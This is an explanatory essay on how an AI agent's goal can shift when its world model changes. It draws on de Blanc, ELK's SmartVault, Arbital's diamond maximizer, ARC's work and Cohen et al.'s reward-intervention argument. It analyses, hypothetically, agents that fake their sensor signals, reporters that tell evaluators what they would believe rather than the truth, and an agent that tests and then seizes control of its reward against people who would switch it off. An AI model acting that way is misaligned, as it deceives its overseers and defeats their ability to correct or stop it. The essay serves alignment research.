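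From this point the agent has a reason to forge the signal. If guarding the diamond succeeds 90% of the time and a taped-up photograph stays in place 99% of the time, the agent expects more value from the photograph (0.99) than from guarding (0.90). Ring and Orseau's delusion-box thresholds now apply to this agent, even though its designer wrote a goal about a diamond.

Each step looks legitimate. The agent replaced a worse model with a better one, kept its original utility function $U$, and holds no false belief about the picture. It found the translation by the same rule that sent the corridor agent to the right end of the corridor. The result resembles an ordinary refinement in which one old category turns out to have two varieties, as carbon turns out to have isotopes. The words "no diamond" in the description of the third state do not prevent this, because the rule ignores labels and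 compares only how states behave, and in this small world a picture behaves like a diamond. A good fit does not settle whether such a translation could ever be correct.

A more accurate camera makes the problem worse. For a camera with error rate $e$, the sensor penalty on the faithful translation is $(1-2e)\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$, which is about 1.76 nats at an error rate of 10%, 4.50 at 1% and 6.89 at 0.1%. The penalty grows because a more reliable camera is less likely, under the old model, to show a clear image of a stone when the pedestal is empty.

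### More sensors

The obvious remedy is to add a second sensor. Suppose the agent can also touch the pedestal, with the same 1% error rate, so each percept combines an image with a touch reading. The table gives the lowest loss, in nats, for each translation.

| Situation | Picture counts as "diamond" | Picture counts as "no diamond" |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 1.39 | 6.37 |
| Camera and touch, and the fake fools only the camera | 6.37 | 6.37 |
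| Camera and touch, and the fake fools both | 1.39 | 10.91 |

In the middle row the two translations tie exactly, because one contradicts the touch sensor, the other contradicts the camera, and the rule gives both sensors equal weight. With more sensors of equal accuracy, the redirecting translation wins whenever the fake fools more than half of them. Each further sensor that the fake fools adds about 4.5 nats to the translation's lead.

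Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a more general result with the same implication. They consider two agents that make identical predictions about some observable variables but explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. One agent can be sure that its latent is a function of the other's, whatever the other's may be, when its own latent meets two conditions. Mediation requires that the observables be independent of one another once the latent is known. Redundancy requires that each observable alone determine the latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium satisfies both for distant parts of the gas, because any one part reveals the temperature and the parts are otherwise independent.

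The proof that no weaker condition would suffice has the second agent take one of the observables itself as its latent. The set-up allows this because an observable trivially explains its own correlation with anything else. The first agent's latent must then be recoverable from that observable alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Suppose the observables are two cameras. In a world without fakes, "there is a diamond on the pedestal" comes close to satisfying both conditions, since either camera reveals it with 1% error and it accounts for their agreement. If a picture can fool both cameras, the variable that satisfies the conditions becomes "the cameras are looking at something that resembles a diamond". The presence of a real diamond no longer satisfies them, because when the pedestal is empty, the cameras still agree about whether a picture is there. If the picture fools only one of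 two error-free sensors, no latent satisfies both conditions, and this is the case in which the two translations tied. The theorem guarantees a translation, but when the delusion is complete, that translation is for the diamond's appearance.

Wentworth and Lorell also argue that concepts largely converge in practice, among people and among neural networks. This is some reason to expect good translations under ordinary conditions, where fakes are rare, but it is weaker evidence about situations that an agent has itself arranged.

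An ingenious designer might still be able to add sensors that no fake can fool. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider this for the SmartVault, an imaginary building in which an AI guards a diamond and humans watch through a camera. They recommend many independent sensors as a precaution but do not want to rely on them, because sophisticated plans might defeat them and because it would be unstable to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. In de Blanc's framework, a new sensor also changes the set of possible percepts, the part of the ontology that was supposed to stay fixed. He lists replacing sensors among the problems he leaves open.

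### Actions that expose the fake

The agent in the example could only wait. The old and new models also share actions, and many actions affect a picture and a diamond differently. Suppose the agent can also peel off whatever covers the lens. Peeling has no effect in the old model, but in the new model it changes the picture state to "no diamond in view" and leaves the other two states unchanged.

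The redirecting translation can no longer fit perfectly. It treats the picture as a diamond, and the old model predicts that peeling leaves a diamond in place, so the translation gives zero probability to what actually happens in the picture state. In its strict form, its total error is therefore infinite. If $\phi^{-1}$ instead sends "diamond" to "no diamond in view" with a probability of about 0.15, the total falls to about 5.09 nats. The best faithful translation has a total of 6.97 nats, so redirection still fits better, but by a smaller margin.

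If the agent has two ways to peel, one for each arm, the order reverses. The redirecting translation scores about 7.67 and the faithful one 7.34, where lower is better. Richer actions therefore help, and with enough of them the faithful translation would score clearly better. But the second arm gives the agent no new information about the picture. It matters only because the formula adds a separate term for every action, so the meaning of "diamond" can depend on how many redundant actions the designer listed.

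A fake can also survive the test if the forged image enters through the cable behind the lens, because peeling leaves it in place. The redirecting translation then has a penalty of 2.77 nats, and the faithful one has a penalty of at least 7.27. As with sensors, the actions distinguish the two translations only to the extent that the delusion is incomplete.

*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, an earlier post from the same line of work as the SmartVault report, proposes a similar remedy for an AI that has to answer questions in terms of a human's simpler model of the world. It suggests that a correct map from the AI's model to the human's should respect transformations such as "suppose the camera rotated a little bit to the left". Rotating the camera in the AI's model and then mapping to the human's model should give the same result as mapping first and then rotating.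 Some states close to an undetectable camera hack contain a visible hack, so a map that treats the undetectable hack as real has to jump abruptly between neighbouring states. The post describes this approach as appealing but reports that attempts to make it work failed. The main obstacle was learning what a transformation such as a rotation does inside the AI's own model without inferring it from the human's model through the map being tested.

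### Preferring some translations in advance

Instead of changing the agent's body, a designer could give the agent a prior over maps that favours faithful translations. If the agent treated the score as a log-likelihood, which de Blanc does not propose, the prior would have to favour the faithful translation by roughly 150 to 1 to overcome the gap of about 5 nats in the camera-only case. When the fake fools both the camera and the touch sensor, the prior would have to favour it by more than 13,000 to 1.

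A general preference for simple maps does not supply such odds. In the example, the two translations differ in one entry and are equally simple. In larger models, simplicity may favour redirection. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* compares two maps from the AI's states to the human's. The intended map, $c$, connects the states directly, for instance by grouping small parts into objects. The indirect map, $c^*$, goes through the observations. It asks what the human would observe in a given AI state and then infers, by the human's own model, what state would have produced that observation:

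$$c^*(s') = P\big(s \mid O(s) = O'(s')\big)$$

Here $s'$ is a state in the AI's model, $s$ is a state in the human's model, and $O'$ and $O$ give the observations that these states produce. The two models share one set of possible observations, as the old and new models do in de Blanc's paper. In the diamond example, with equal prior probabilities for "diamond" and "no diamond", the indirect map sends the picture state to "diamond" with probability 0.98.

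The indirect map needs only the two models, whereas the intended map also has to specify $c$, which may be complicated. The post's author admits that this comparison is not solid and that $c$ might turn out to be simple. *Prizes for ELK proposals* raises the same concern about searching for "any mapping" between the two models. The search may return one that translates the observations correctly and then fills in everything else from them.

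In Christiano and colleagues' version, a "reporter" attached to the AI's predictive model answers questions about the vault. The reporter could be a direct translator, which reads the answers from the model's own representation of the diamond, or a human simulator, which reads only the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. Both give the same answers on every case that humans can judge correctly, so training on those cases does not distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues tried several ways of penalizing the human simulator, and for each one they looked for a case in which the penalty fails.

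- **Complexity.** The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity should favour the translator. But the simulator's size depends only on the human model, while the translator may grow with the predictive model, without any obvious limit.
- **Computation.** The translator can reuse inferences that the predictive model has already made. This helps less if inference in the human's model is easy. The report treats this as a more hopeful avenue than the others.
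- **Reliance on late results.** The predicted video comes at the end of the model's computation, so it looks suspicious when a reporter depends on it. Yet a robber might first rig the camera and then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. A reporter can then establish early on that humans will believe the diamond is safe, before the model has settled whether the theft takes place.
- **Working with many models.** The simulator reads only the video, so it would work with almost any predictive model, and a penalty could target this. A bad reporter can evade it by memorizing the model it is attached to and giving nonsense answers for any other, which is cheap if that model is simple to describe.

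These counterexamples are worst cases by design. A method fails the test if it fails in any consistent world that someone can imagine, so the counterexamples do not show that a trained system would usually pick the simulator. But the first penalty protects even less against an agent that translates its own goal than it does in the vault. The agent already stores its old model, because its goal is defined in that model, so running the old model on forged percepts adds nothing to the penalty.

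Feedback from the designer does not settle the matter either. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a theorem about training an agent to report what it believes. The evaluator cannot observe everything, so it must score the agent's answers by its best guess. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, and the training method does not favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others. Then the method may produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally in training reports what the evaluator would believe.

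The first result shows what is possible, not how likely it is. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the agent, since these may favour one agent over another that behaves the same way. More significantly for the diamond agent, Friedl and colleagues assume that the evaluator and the agent use the same set of variables, which sets ontology mismatch aside. Even with shared variables, a fact can differ from how it appears to the evaluator. A change of ontology adds the problem of deciding which new variable the question is about, and Friedl and colleagues note that it is unclear what an honest answer would be when no variable matches.

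### An old model that already knows about fakes

The old model in the example could not represent a diamond that only seems to be there, so both available matches for the picture state were bad. But most people's idea of a diamond already allows for fakes. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* makes the same assumption about its human, whose model includes a state in which a hacked camera shows a cat that is not in the room. The intended map sends the real cat to the real cat and the fake to the fake, while the indirect map sends both to the real cat.

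Suppose the diamond agent's old model has a third state, "no diamond, something over the lens", which produces a stone image 99% of the time and has a utility of 0. The old and new models now match one to one, and the faithful translation between them has no error. But if the agent can only wait, a translation that maps the real diamond to "something over the lens" and the picture to "diamond" also has no error. The two states produce the same images and neither ever changes, so the models' structure doesn't distinguish them, and the agent may end up assigning full utility to the picture and none to the stone.

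In both models, peeling exposes the picture but leaves the stone unchanged, so the faithful translation still fits perfectly and the swapped one no longer does. An old model with a separate state for fakes therefore helps a good deal, provided the agent also has actions that reveal the difference.

The indirect map would go wrong even with this model, because it relies on the old model's prior probabilities. If the old model treats genuine diamonds as a thousand times as common as covered lenses, the map assigns a probability of about 0.999 to a genuine diamond when given an image of a stone. Even if the agent's new model is certain that a picture covers the lens, that information is lost because the map uses only the image to infer the old model's state.

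The translation also depends on which fakes the old model includes. Christiano and colleagues imagine an attack on the vault that corrupts a computer's memory through a fact about transistors that no human knows. Similarly, the diamond agent may learn of a forgery in the cable, which produces an image of the stone and is unaffected by peeling. Its old model contains a state for covered lenses, but a covered lens changes when the agent peels it and the forgery does not, so the old state that behaves most like the forgery is "diamond". On de Blanc's score, where lower is better, that translation scores 2.77 nats, compared with about 4.75 for classing the forgery with covered lenses and more than 7 for classing it as a plain empty pedestal.

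## Finding diamonds in a learned world model

The diamond agent went wrong because its goal was defined as a state of a crude model, and a fitting procedure determined what that state corresponded to in a better one. A designer might hope to avoid this by defining diamond so exactly that nothing is left to interpret. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wrote much of Arbital, described a problem there that makes conditions as favorable as possible for this approach.

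### The diamond maximizer

A diamond maximizer is a program that would turn about as much matter into diamond as any agent physically could. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* sets the task of describing such a program, which may use an impossibly large computer. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, where any nucleus with six protons counts as carbon. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this arrangement, so a million such atoms that last a year contribute a million atom-years.

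The definition is a little loose, since it also counts the central carbon atom in each molecule of neopentane gas, which is bonded to four others. But only one in five carbon atoms in the gas qualifies, while almost all of those in a large diamond do, so maximizing the count would still produce diamond or a closely related material. Under Arbital's criteria, any precise definition will do if maximizing it produces no surprises.

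Making diamond the goal avoids the difficulty of saying what people value. If nobody can describe a program that makes diamonds, the complexity of human values can't be the only obstacle. Assuming unlimited computing power also rules out the possibility that the agent fails because it is too slow to plan well.

If the program ran on a physical computer, even a giant one, it would have to understand that a falling anvil could smash it, build successors that share its goal, and deal with other agents that can predict its choices. The unreflective diamond maximizer is a simplified version in which the computer is outside the physics of its universe, as AIXI's is, and no other agent predicts the program. According to Arbital, the main remaining difficulty is plausibly finding the diamonds in the agent's model.

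According to Arbital, that difficulty has two sources. The designer may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, since something unknown may lie beneath quarks. Or the designer may know this exactly but not know how the agent's model represents it. More computing power helps the agent predict and plan, but it solves neither problem, because the designer still has to supply a test for recognizing diamonds in the model.

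### A model with one readable part

AIXI-tl, a finite version of AIXI, considers only programs that are shorter than $l$ bits and run in less than time $t$, so a designer could print out every step of every program. The programs would still be black boxes, as in AIXI, except for the percepts they predict.

A program that predicts percepts well may work in a very strange way. In one of Arbital's examples, a program simulates a large universe, locates a civilization that evolved there, and gets it to forecast the agent's next percept. To count real diamonds, the utility function would have to find the civilization inside the program, decode its thinking, and find a concept that resembles "diamond". Even then, it would work only if someone there had already estimated how much diamond the agent's world contains. No known rule could do this and also find the diamonds in a program that simulates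 atoms directly.

The designer can therefore only specify goals about percepts. An agent that values pictures of diamonds will arrange to receive those pictures, much as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent arranged to receive the percepts it valued.

### An agent that can believe only in atoms

Another option is to fix in advance how every hypothesis represents the world. A designer who knows about atoms but not about nuclei could make each of the agent's hypotheses a simulated universe of classical atoms. Each atom is a record with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 records whose list contains exactly four type-6 records. Arbital calls this agent AIXI-atomic.

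Classical physics gives wrong answers even about the glow of hot objects, so the designer adds ad hoc rules that reproduce everything people have observed so far. The designer also adds a rule that converts simulated light on a simulated webcam into predicted percepts. In a universe of classical atoms, the resulting agent would maximize actual diamonds.

In our universe, the webcam will eventually show the results of quantum experiments. AIXI-atomic can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows that. The simplest remaining explanation is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. Under this hypothesis, the diamonds around the agent are data inside the computer and have no value to the agent. The agent would act to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer,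 but Arbital doesn't predict what actions it would take.

Letting the agent believe in quantum universes doesn't help if the utility function still can't find any carbon in them. Suppose it gives every quantum universe the same utility $c$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the agent assigns to atomic universes. Then

$$EU(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,c + \varepsilon\,E_{\text{atomic}}[U \mid a]$$

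The first term is the same for every action, so only the second affects the choice, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, and the agent can either turn an asteroid into diamond or flash lights at its webcam in the hope that someone outside the giant computer will respond by making one diamond. If the asteroid has no effect outside the computer, the agent flashes the lights. In de Blanc's terms, the utility function is undefined on the new states, and assigning them all a constant value drastically affects the agent's behavior.

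This failure differs from redirection because AIXI-atomic never comes to value its own signal. Its goal still concerns an outside object, but one that exists only in a far-fetched hypothesis. Building quantum fields into the hypotheses would avoid this error, but the next discovery in physics could cause a similar one. Arbital points out that the current picture of fundamental physics is less than a century old.

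### Utility rebinding

The designer wanted AIXI-atomic to undergo utility rebinding, in which "carbon" comes to mean a nucleus with six protons and the agent goes on making diamonds. The match seems obvious, since such a nucleus does everything carbon did in the old model, including bonding to four neighbours, but Arbital has no formula that produces this match.

The definition in *Diamond maximizer* allows a carbon atom to have any number of neutrons, so carbon-14 counts, but a designer who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have written that clause.

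The answer seems to matter little for diamonds, but Arbital's parallel case is more serious. People are used to caring about whole human minds, and then they learn that minds depend on parts, such as a frontal cortex of a certain size and particular abilities. Chimpanzees have some of these parts and lack others. Anyone who redefines "person" in terms of the parts decides how much chimpanzees matter, perhaps without noticing. Knowing all the facts about chimpanzee brains would not settle how much they matter. A formula for rebinding would therefore have to make some value judgements as well as match old things to new ones. Arbital suggests studying the two jobs separately, for instance by first asking how an agent should rebind "carbon" in a world with only one isotope of it.

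An agent could ask its programmers about doubtful cases, but its goal then has to refer to the programmers, and that reference also needs rebinding when its world model changes. If the agent identifies its programmers as arrangements of carbon atoms, it may fail to find them in a new model that contains only quantum fields.

### Models a designer can read

Arbital calls the middle course between arbitrary programs and classical atoms a transparent prior. The designer requires every hypothesis to use a language that the utility function can read, but leaves the contents open. One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables at successive time steps with arrows from causes to effects. Such networks can describe very many kinds of world, and in all of them it makes sense to ask what caused a percept.

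The hope is that the simplest accurate model in the language would already include diamond as a category, say number 803,844 on a long list. The designer would still have to find the right entry. The simplest model might also be a network that simulates some other, unreadable program, which would leave the designer with a black box again.

One way to find the entry is to describe what it should look like. Arbital, for example, describes carbon as a thing made of six smaller things of one kind, near six of a second kind and six of a third, with bonds to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement. The three kinds are electrons, protons and neutrons. Such a description is a binding specification, an idea Hibbard developed for agents that learn their models. The designer can repeat the search whenever the model changes.

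This kind of description handles the picture on the lens much better than translation by matching predictions did, because paper and ink don't have the structure of diamond. But the designer has to guess how an unknown model will describe matter. The description may also match a detailed simulation of a diamond, if the language describes simulated atoms in the same terms as real ones. It can also settle doubtful cases by accident. For example, the pattern as written requires six neutrons, so carbon-14 doesn't match.

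### Where "the cause" stops

Someone who knows no chemistry can still point at a diamond. Similarly, one proposal is to show an agent pictures of diamonds and define its goal as whatever caused the pictures. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* gives the example of an agent that should learn that a strawberry is the object that caused the pixels, not the pixels themselves.

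But a picture of a diamond has many causes. Heat and pressure formed the diamond, light bounced off it, a lens focused the light on a chip, and the chip sent a signal down a cable. If any of these steps had gone differently, the picture would have been different or would not exist.

| Cause of the picture | What an agent that values this cause could produce |
|---|---|
| Heat and pressure underground | hot, compressed carbon, whether or not it becomes diamond |
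| The stone | diamonds |
| Light leaving the stone | a hologram that gives off the same light |
| The image on the camera's chip | a photograph held against the lens |
| The signal in the cable | a device that feeds pictures into the cable |

The word "cause" applies equally well to every row. The earliest cause lies past the stone, in geology and eventually the laws of physics, and the nearest is the cable. The cable is also a better predictor of the picture than the stone is. If each of the four steps from stone to percept works 99% of the time, a stone leads to a picture about 96% of the time, while a signal in the cable leads to one 99% of the time. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) traces a similar chain from a strawberry farm to a person pressing a button, and finds that the later links are better predictors there too.

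### The latest common cause

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the SmartVault report, has proposed a way to select one link. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains it with a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid. In the example, scientists can see only two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of time steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. They train a model to predict the readings and want to know which part of the model corresponds to the unseen object that travels from A to B.

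ARC looks for the reason the model produces the correlation. If all cells were independent, there would be no correlation. A better argument is based on gliders. A random starting grid has about a 0.004% chance of containing a glider at a given place, the cells ahead of it are usually empty, and a glider with a clear path sets off A and then B. To judge a new case, the scientists check whether a glider formed and nothing got in its way.

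Things other than gliders can occasionally set off both sensors, including a machine designed to fool the scientists. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation. The scientists can then ask whether any argument explains at least 99.9% of it without covering the new case. If the machine caused the new case, an argument that covers only gliders meets that threshold, so the scientists treat the case as a possible fake.

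This test is too strict in one respect. The usual explanation includes how gliders form, so a glider from an unusual source would also fail the test. ARC suggests defining the glider as the latest common cause of the two sensors' firing, which leaves out everything that happened earlier.

When two cameras watch the diamond from different sides, the method can look for the latest common cause of their images. The image on one camera's chip isn't a common cause, because it doesn't affect the other camera. The underground heat and pressure that formed the diamond affected both images, but long before the stone reached the pedestal. The latest common cause is, roughly, the stone with light falling on it. If a fake fools both cameras, the fake is the latest common cause, but it isn't the usual reason the cameras agree, so the method should flag it. De Blanc's rule, by contrast, accepted a fake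 that fooled both sensors.

The method may also reject things that people would accept. ARC expects it to reject an atom-by-atom replica of a strawberry, because the replica's colour, shape and seeds go together thanks to a copying machine and not for the usual reason. It would even reject a berry grown from a synthesized copy of a strawberry's genome. ARC defends this result with the case of an AI that is asked to move a person and instead kills him and puts a perfect copy at the destination. But this strictness could seriously handicap a diamond maximizer, whose whole task is making diamonds. If the agent learned about diamonds from mined stones, diamonds from a new industrial process might not count. ARC also says it is unsure whether the latest-common-cause idea will work, since its notion of an explanation is still informal.

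Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a test for any such method. The agent first learns with a limited range of actions, while the valued thing and the signal always occur together. It then gains more actions, including easier ways to produce the signal alone. The method passes if the agent uses its new abilities to produce more of the valued thing. The test must also let the agent interfere with every sensor, because an agent might otherwise pass by valuing a signal that it can't fake.

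### Simulators as the most probable cause

Even a method that stops at the right link depends on the agent's beliefs about what lies behind its percepts, and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the SmartVault report, raised the possibility that somebody else could control those beliefs. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* sets out the argument. Suppose a powerful agent far away runs many simulations of AIs that can't tell themselves apart from ours. If there are 99,999 simulated copies and our AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of them or the original, it concludes with 99.999% confidence that it is in a simulation. The most probable cause of its pictures of diamonds is then something in the distant agent's computer, and that agent can choose what it is.

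No signal has to travel between the two agents, and the distant one need not even exist, because the damage comes from what the local AI believes about it. Arbital lists three conditions:

1. The local AI reasons about where in the world its percepts come from.
2. It thinks that distant superintelligences probably care about what happens here and take into account how other agents model their choices.
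3. Its goal depends on its beliefs about the environment.

AIXI-atomic arrived at the giant atomic computer because it could not consider any better hypothesis. Here, an agent without that restriction may reach a similar conclusion.

Christiano declined to have the problem named after him. In the comments he wrote that others had probably already seen it and that it wasn't the place to focus for now. Arbital credits Rolf Nelson with an earlier, less general version. Arbital suggests keeping an AI from thinking about distant superintelligences at all. One commenter called this futile because people can already imagine these scenarios.

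Another reply in the comments is that an AI which is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation would make thousands of wrong predictions, and should learn from the first hundred that it isn't in one. But if the simulations exist, most of the AIs that reason this way are right, and correcting errors doesn't protect the original AI.

A related argument concerns the prior that AIXI uses, in which a program's weight halves with every extra bit. A program for the real world has to specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions and the location of the agent's sensors. A program for a simulated world has to specify the simulators' universe and the location of the simulation inside it. If the second description is 40 bits longer, each simulation gets about a trillionth of the real world's weight, but a trillion simulations would make up the difference. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior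 argument* is by a former sceptic who came to find this partly persuasive because the prior ignores the fact that a predictor has to run on some computer in the world, and so gives no extra weight to locations where a predictor might be. Simulators who care only about decision makers supply that information without adding bits to the program.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* still lists many obstacles. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life early and have vast computing power, and its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes. The paper's guess is that the prior is probably not corrupted in practice. That seems a fair reading of an argument nobody has worked out in detail, but a designer who defines a goal by its most probable cause has to rely on that guess.

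### Values that refer to someone's model

Diamonds exist, but people can also value things that may not. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth asks how an AI could serve someone with such values. His example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what the AI should do.

Wentworth models a person as an ideal planner with a world model. Most of the model's variables, including trees, cars and other people's happiness, are latent, and the person's utility is a function of the variables' actual values. The pointers problem is to find out what, if anything, these variables correspond to in the world or in another model, and to say what "correspond" means.

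Showing the person pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking doesn't solve the problem. An AI that did this might learn that people prefer genocides that stay out of the news. Asking the person to rank the AI's actions avoids the pictures, but the person can't compute all the consequences and may have a model of the world that is mistaken or can't represent the action. A premodern thinker, for example, couldn't have ranked plans for genetic engineering. Watching the person's behaviour doesn't show how much they value the happiness of people their choices never affect.

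The AI may predict badly if it uses the person's model, but if it uses its own, the variables that the person's values depend on may be undefined. De Blanc's agent faced the same gap between two models, but the old model was its own, whereas an AI has to infer a person's.

Wentworth sees hope in some cases. Examining one tree tells an observer something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model would probably notice the pattern. Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 theorem gives a guarantee of this kind for variables that satisfy mediation and redundancy. Such variables don't always exist. For two observables, an exact variable of this kind exists only if some quantity can be determined from either one alone and the two are independent once that quantity is known.

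The theorem also tolerates small errors, which matters because exact cases are rare. In one of the paper's examples, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the batches have different majority sides only about 2% of the time, so the majority side is nearly redundant. Anyone who knows the coin's bias can therefore nearly always work out the majority side. Knowing the majority side isn't enough to work out the bias, since many biases give a majority of heads.

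The theorem guarantees a translation for some claims about ghosts but not others. Suppose a person hears knocking in two rooms whenever "a ghost is in the house", and an AI predicts the same knocking from a loose pipe. If the knocking in either room is enough to tell whether the ghost is there, and the ghost's presence explains why the rooms agree, then the state of the pipe determines the person's variable. The translation succeeds, although the person may not accept a pipe as the thing they cared about. The theorem doesn't guarantee a translation for "the ghost is happy", because nothing in either room shows whether it is true.

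The theorem assumes that the two models make identical predictions, but an agent usually replaces its model because the new one predicts better, so the assumption is unlikely to hold across an ontological crisis. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's paper commented that a version for approximate agreement would be very powerful because it would cover pairs where one agent is much smarter than the other.

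Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation takes a different approach to explaining which latent variables a good model should contain. Abram Demski introduced the theory to a wider audience in *Condensation* (November 2025). He contrasts it with Shannon's information theory, which is about how best to encode information when all of it has to be encoded.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) contains a formal definition of a person's ontology. It consists of a finite set of features $\Omega$ and a function $\lambda$ that gives the degree to which each feature is present in a course of events $\xi$. The person likes feature $\omega$ to degree $R(\omega)$, and the value of the whole course of events is

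$$G(\xi) = \sum_{\omega \in \Omega} \lambda(\xi)(\omega)\, R(\omega)$$

If the diamond is present for five steps, at 1 point each, and a guard is injured once, at −10, the total is −5. The person may be unable to compute the features, but $\lambda$ gives each of them a definite value in every course of events. The definition therefore assumes the link between model and world that a solution to the pointers problem must provide, and it would be most useful once someone had established that link.

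A commenter on Arbital's page rejects the diamond maximizer's starting point, arguing that the difficulty arises only because the designer specifies a world model by hand and defines diamond in it, which nearly everyone agrees is a dead end. An agent that had learned what "programmer" means from its percepts could use the same method again after its theory of physics changed, and its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust with the rest. This is a strong reply to the problem with AIXI-atomic, which came from a fixed list of atoms. It is less convincing about the photograph on the lens, because a method that learns the meaning of "diamond" from percepts has to find something in them that favours the stone over a good fake.

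## Why evidence does not separate a signal from what it signals

If a designer cannot define the goal, the agent could learn it from a person who rewards it when the world is satisfactory, by inferring from the rewards what satisfies that person. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such an agent can never distinguish the signal from what it signals. A large reward may mean that the world is in a good state, or that sending the reward was itself what the person wanted, and they hold that no observation can refute the second reading. An agent that adopts the second reading has a reason to seize control of its own reward.

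### The box, the camera and the card

Cohen goes through the argument premise by premise in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. His thought experiment assumes away the difficulty of judging the world. A magic box correctly displays how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be, a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the computer gives it to the agent as its reward. The agent has to learn which actions raise the number.

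It can explain its past rewards in at least two ways. On the distal hypothesis, the reward equals the number on the box. On the proximal hypothesis, the reward equals the number that the camera sees. (Cohen takes the names from a problem in philosophy, the problem of distal content.)

| Situation | Box | Camera sees | Reward on the distal hypothesis | Reward on the proximal hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
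| Ordinary day | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The world improves | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Card reading 1 before the camera | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

On honest data the two hypotheses predict the same rewards, so Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and their ratio never moves:

$$\frac{P(\text{proximal} \mid r_1, \dots, r_n)}{P(\text{distal} \mid r_1, \dots, r_n)} = \frac{P(\text{proximal})}{P(\text{distal})}$$

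If these are the only two hypotheses and the proximal one starts at 1%, it is still at 1% after a million rewards for which the box and the camera agree. To separate the hypotheses, the agent has to make the box and the camera disagree, for instance by holding a card that reads 1 in front of the camera. The reward then matches the card, because the reward physically reaches the agent through the camera.

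Cohen needs six premises to get from here to an agent that takes control of its reward:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming preference for the distal hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. Some course of action would give the agent lasting control of its reward, and the agent can find it.
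6. A sufficiently advanced agent beats less capable opponents, such as people who want to stop it, whenever winning is possible.

Cohen supports the first premise by imagining an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use its first few attempts at each game to work out what earns reward.

Premises 1 to 4 lead to the test with the card, and premises 5 and 6 lead to what follows. Cohen thinks the agent would use all available resources to protect the camera's number, since any remaining chance of interference lowers its expected reward. If that chance were one in a million, the agent would still try to reduce it to one in ten million. Quietly changing a memory cell would be easier but would bring less reward in the long run, because people would notice and switch the machine off.

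### What one test is worth

Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.5 per step, the agent gives the proximal hypothesis a probability of 0.01, and 1,000 steps remain after the test. If the card works, the agent can earn 1 instead of 0.5 at every later step, a total gain of 500, so the expected gain is $0.01 \times 500 = 5$. If the card fails, the agent puts it away and loses at most one step's reward, 0.5.

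More generally, let $p$ be the probability of the proximal hypothesis and $n$ the number of later steps. Counting the test step itself, and assuming that a failed test costs a full step's reward, the test pays when

$$0.5\,p\,(n+1) > 0.5\,(1-p) \iff p > \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

For 1,000 steps the threshold is about 0.1%. An agent with a long future should therefore test even a hypothesis it considers very unlikely, which is why Cohen's critics have mostly disputed the premises that determine $p$ and $n$.

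An inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some hypotheses over others, could make $p$ very small. If the agent halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description, as AIXI does, it skips the test only when the proximal hypothesis is longer than the distal one by about 10 bits at 1,000 steps, or about 20 bits at a million. Cohen accepts that the gap is probably much larger for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a hypothesis that includes planet Earth, a computer that simulates the game and some way to interfere with that computer, so a rational chess program would never use a move to test the longer hypothesis. But he argues that the gap shrinks for an agent that has to model computers and cameras anyway, since the proximal hypothesis then needs little extra description.

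One of Cohen's interviewers suggested that the designer could widen the gap by putting cards in front of the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false. Cohen answered that the button is another physical signal, so "the number the camera sees while nobody presses the button" fits all the data and is only slightly longer than the earlier hypothesis. He grants that many such interventions might eventually make the proximal hypothesis too long for the agent to consider, and he would like someone to investigate this.

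A short horizon makes $n$ small. If the agent cares about only five later rewards, the threshold rises to one in seven. Cohen agrees that premise 4 fails for a sufficiently short-sighted agent, but he warns that the horizon depends on some device in the world. If a clock ends the period the agent cares about, the designer has to consider how long the agent would need to break the clock.

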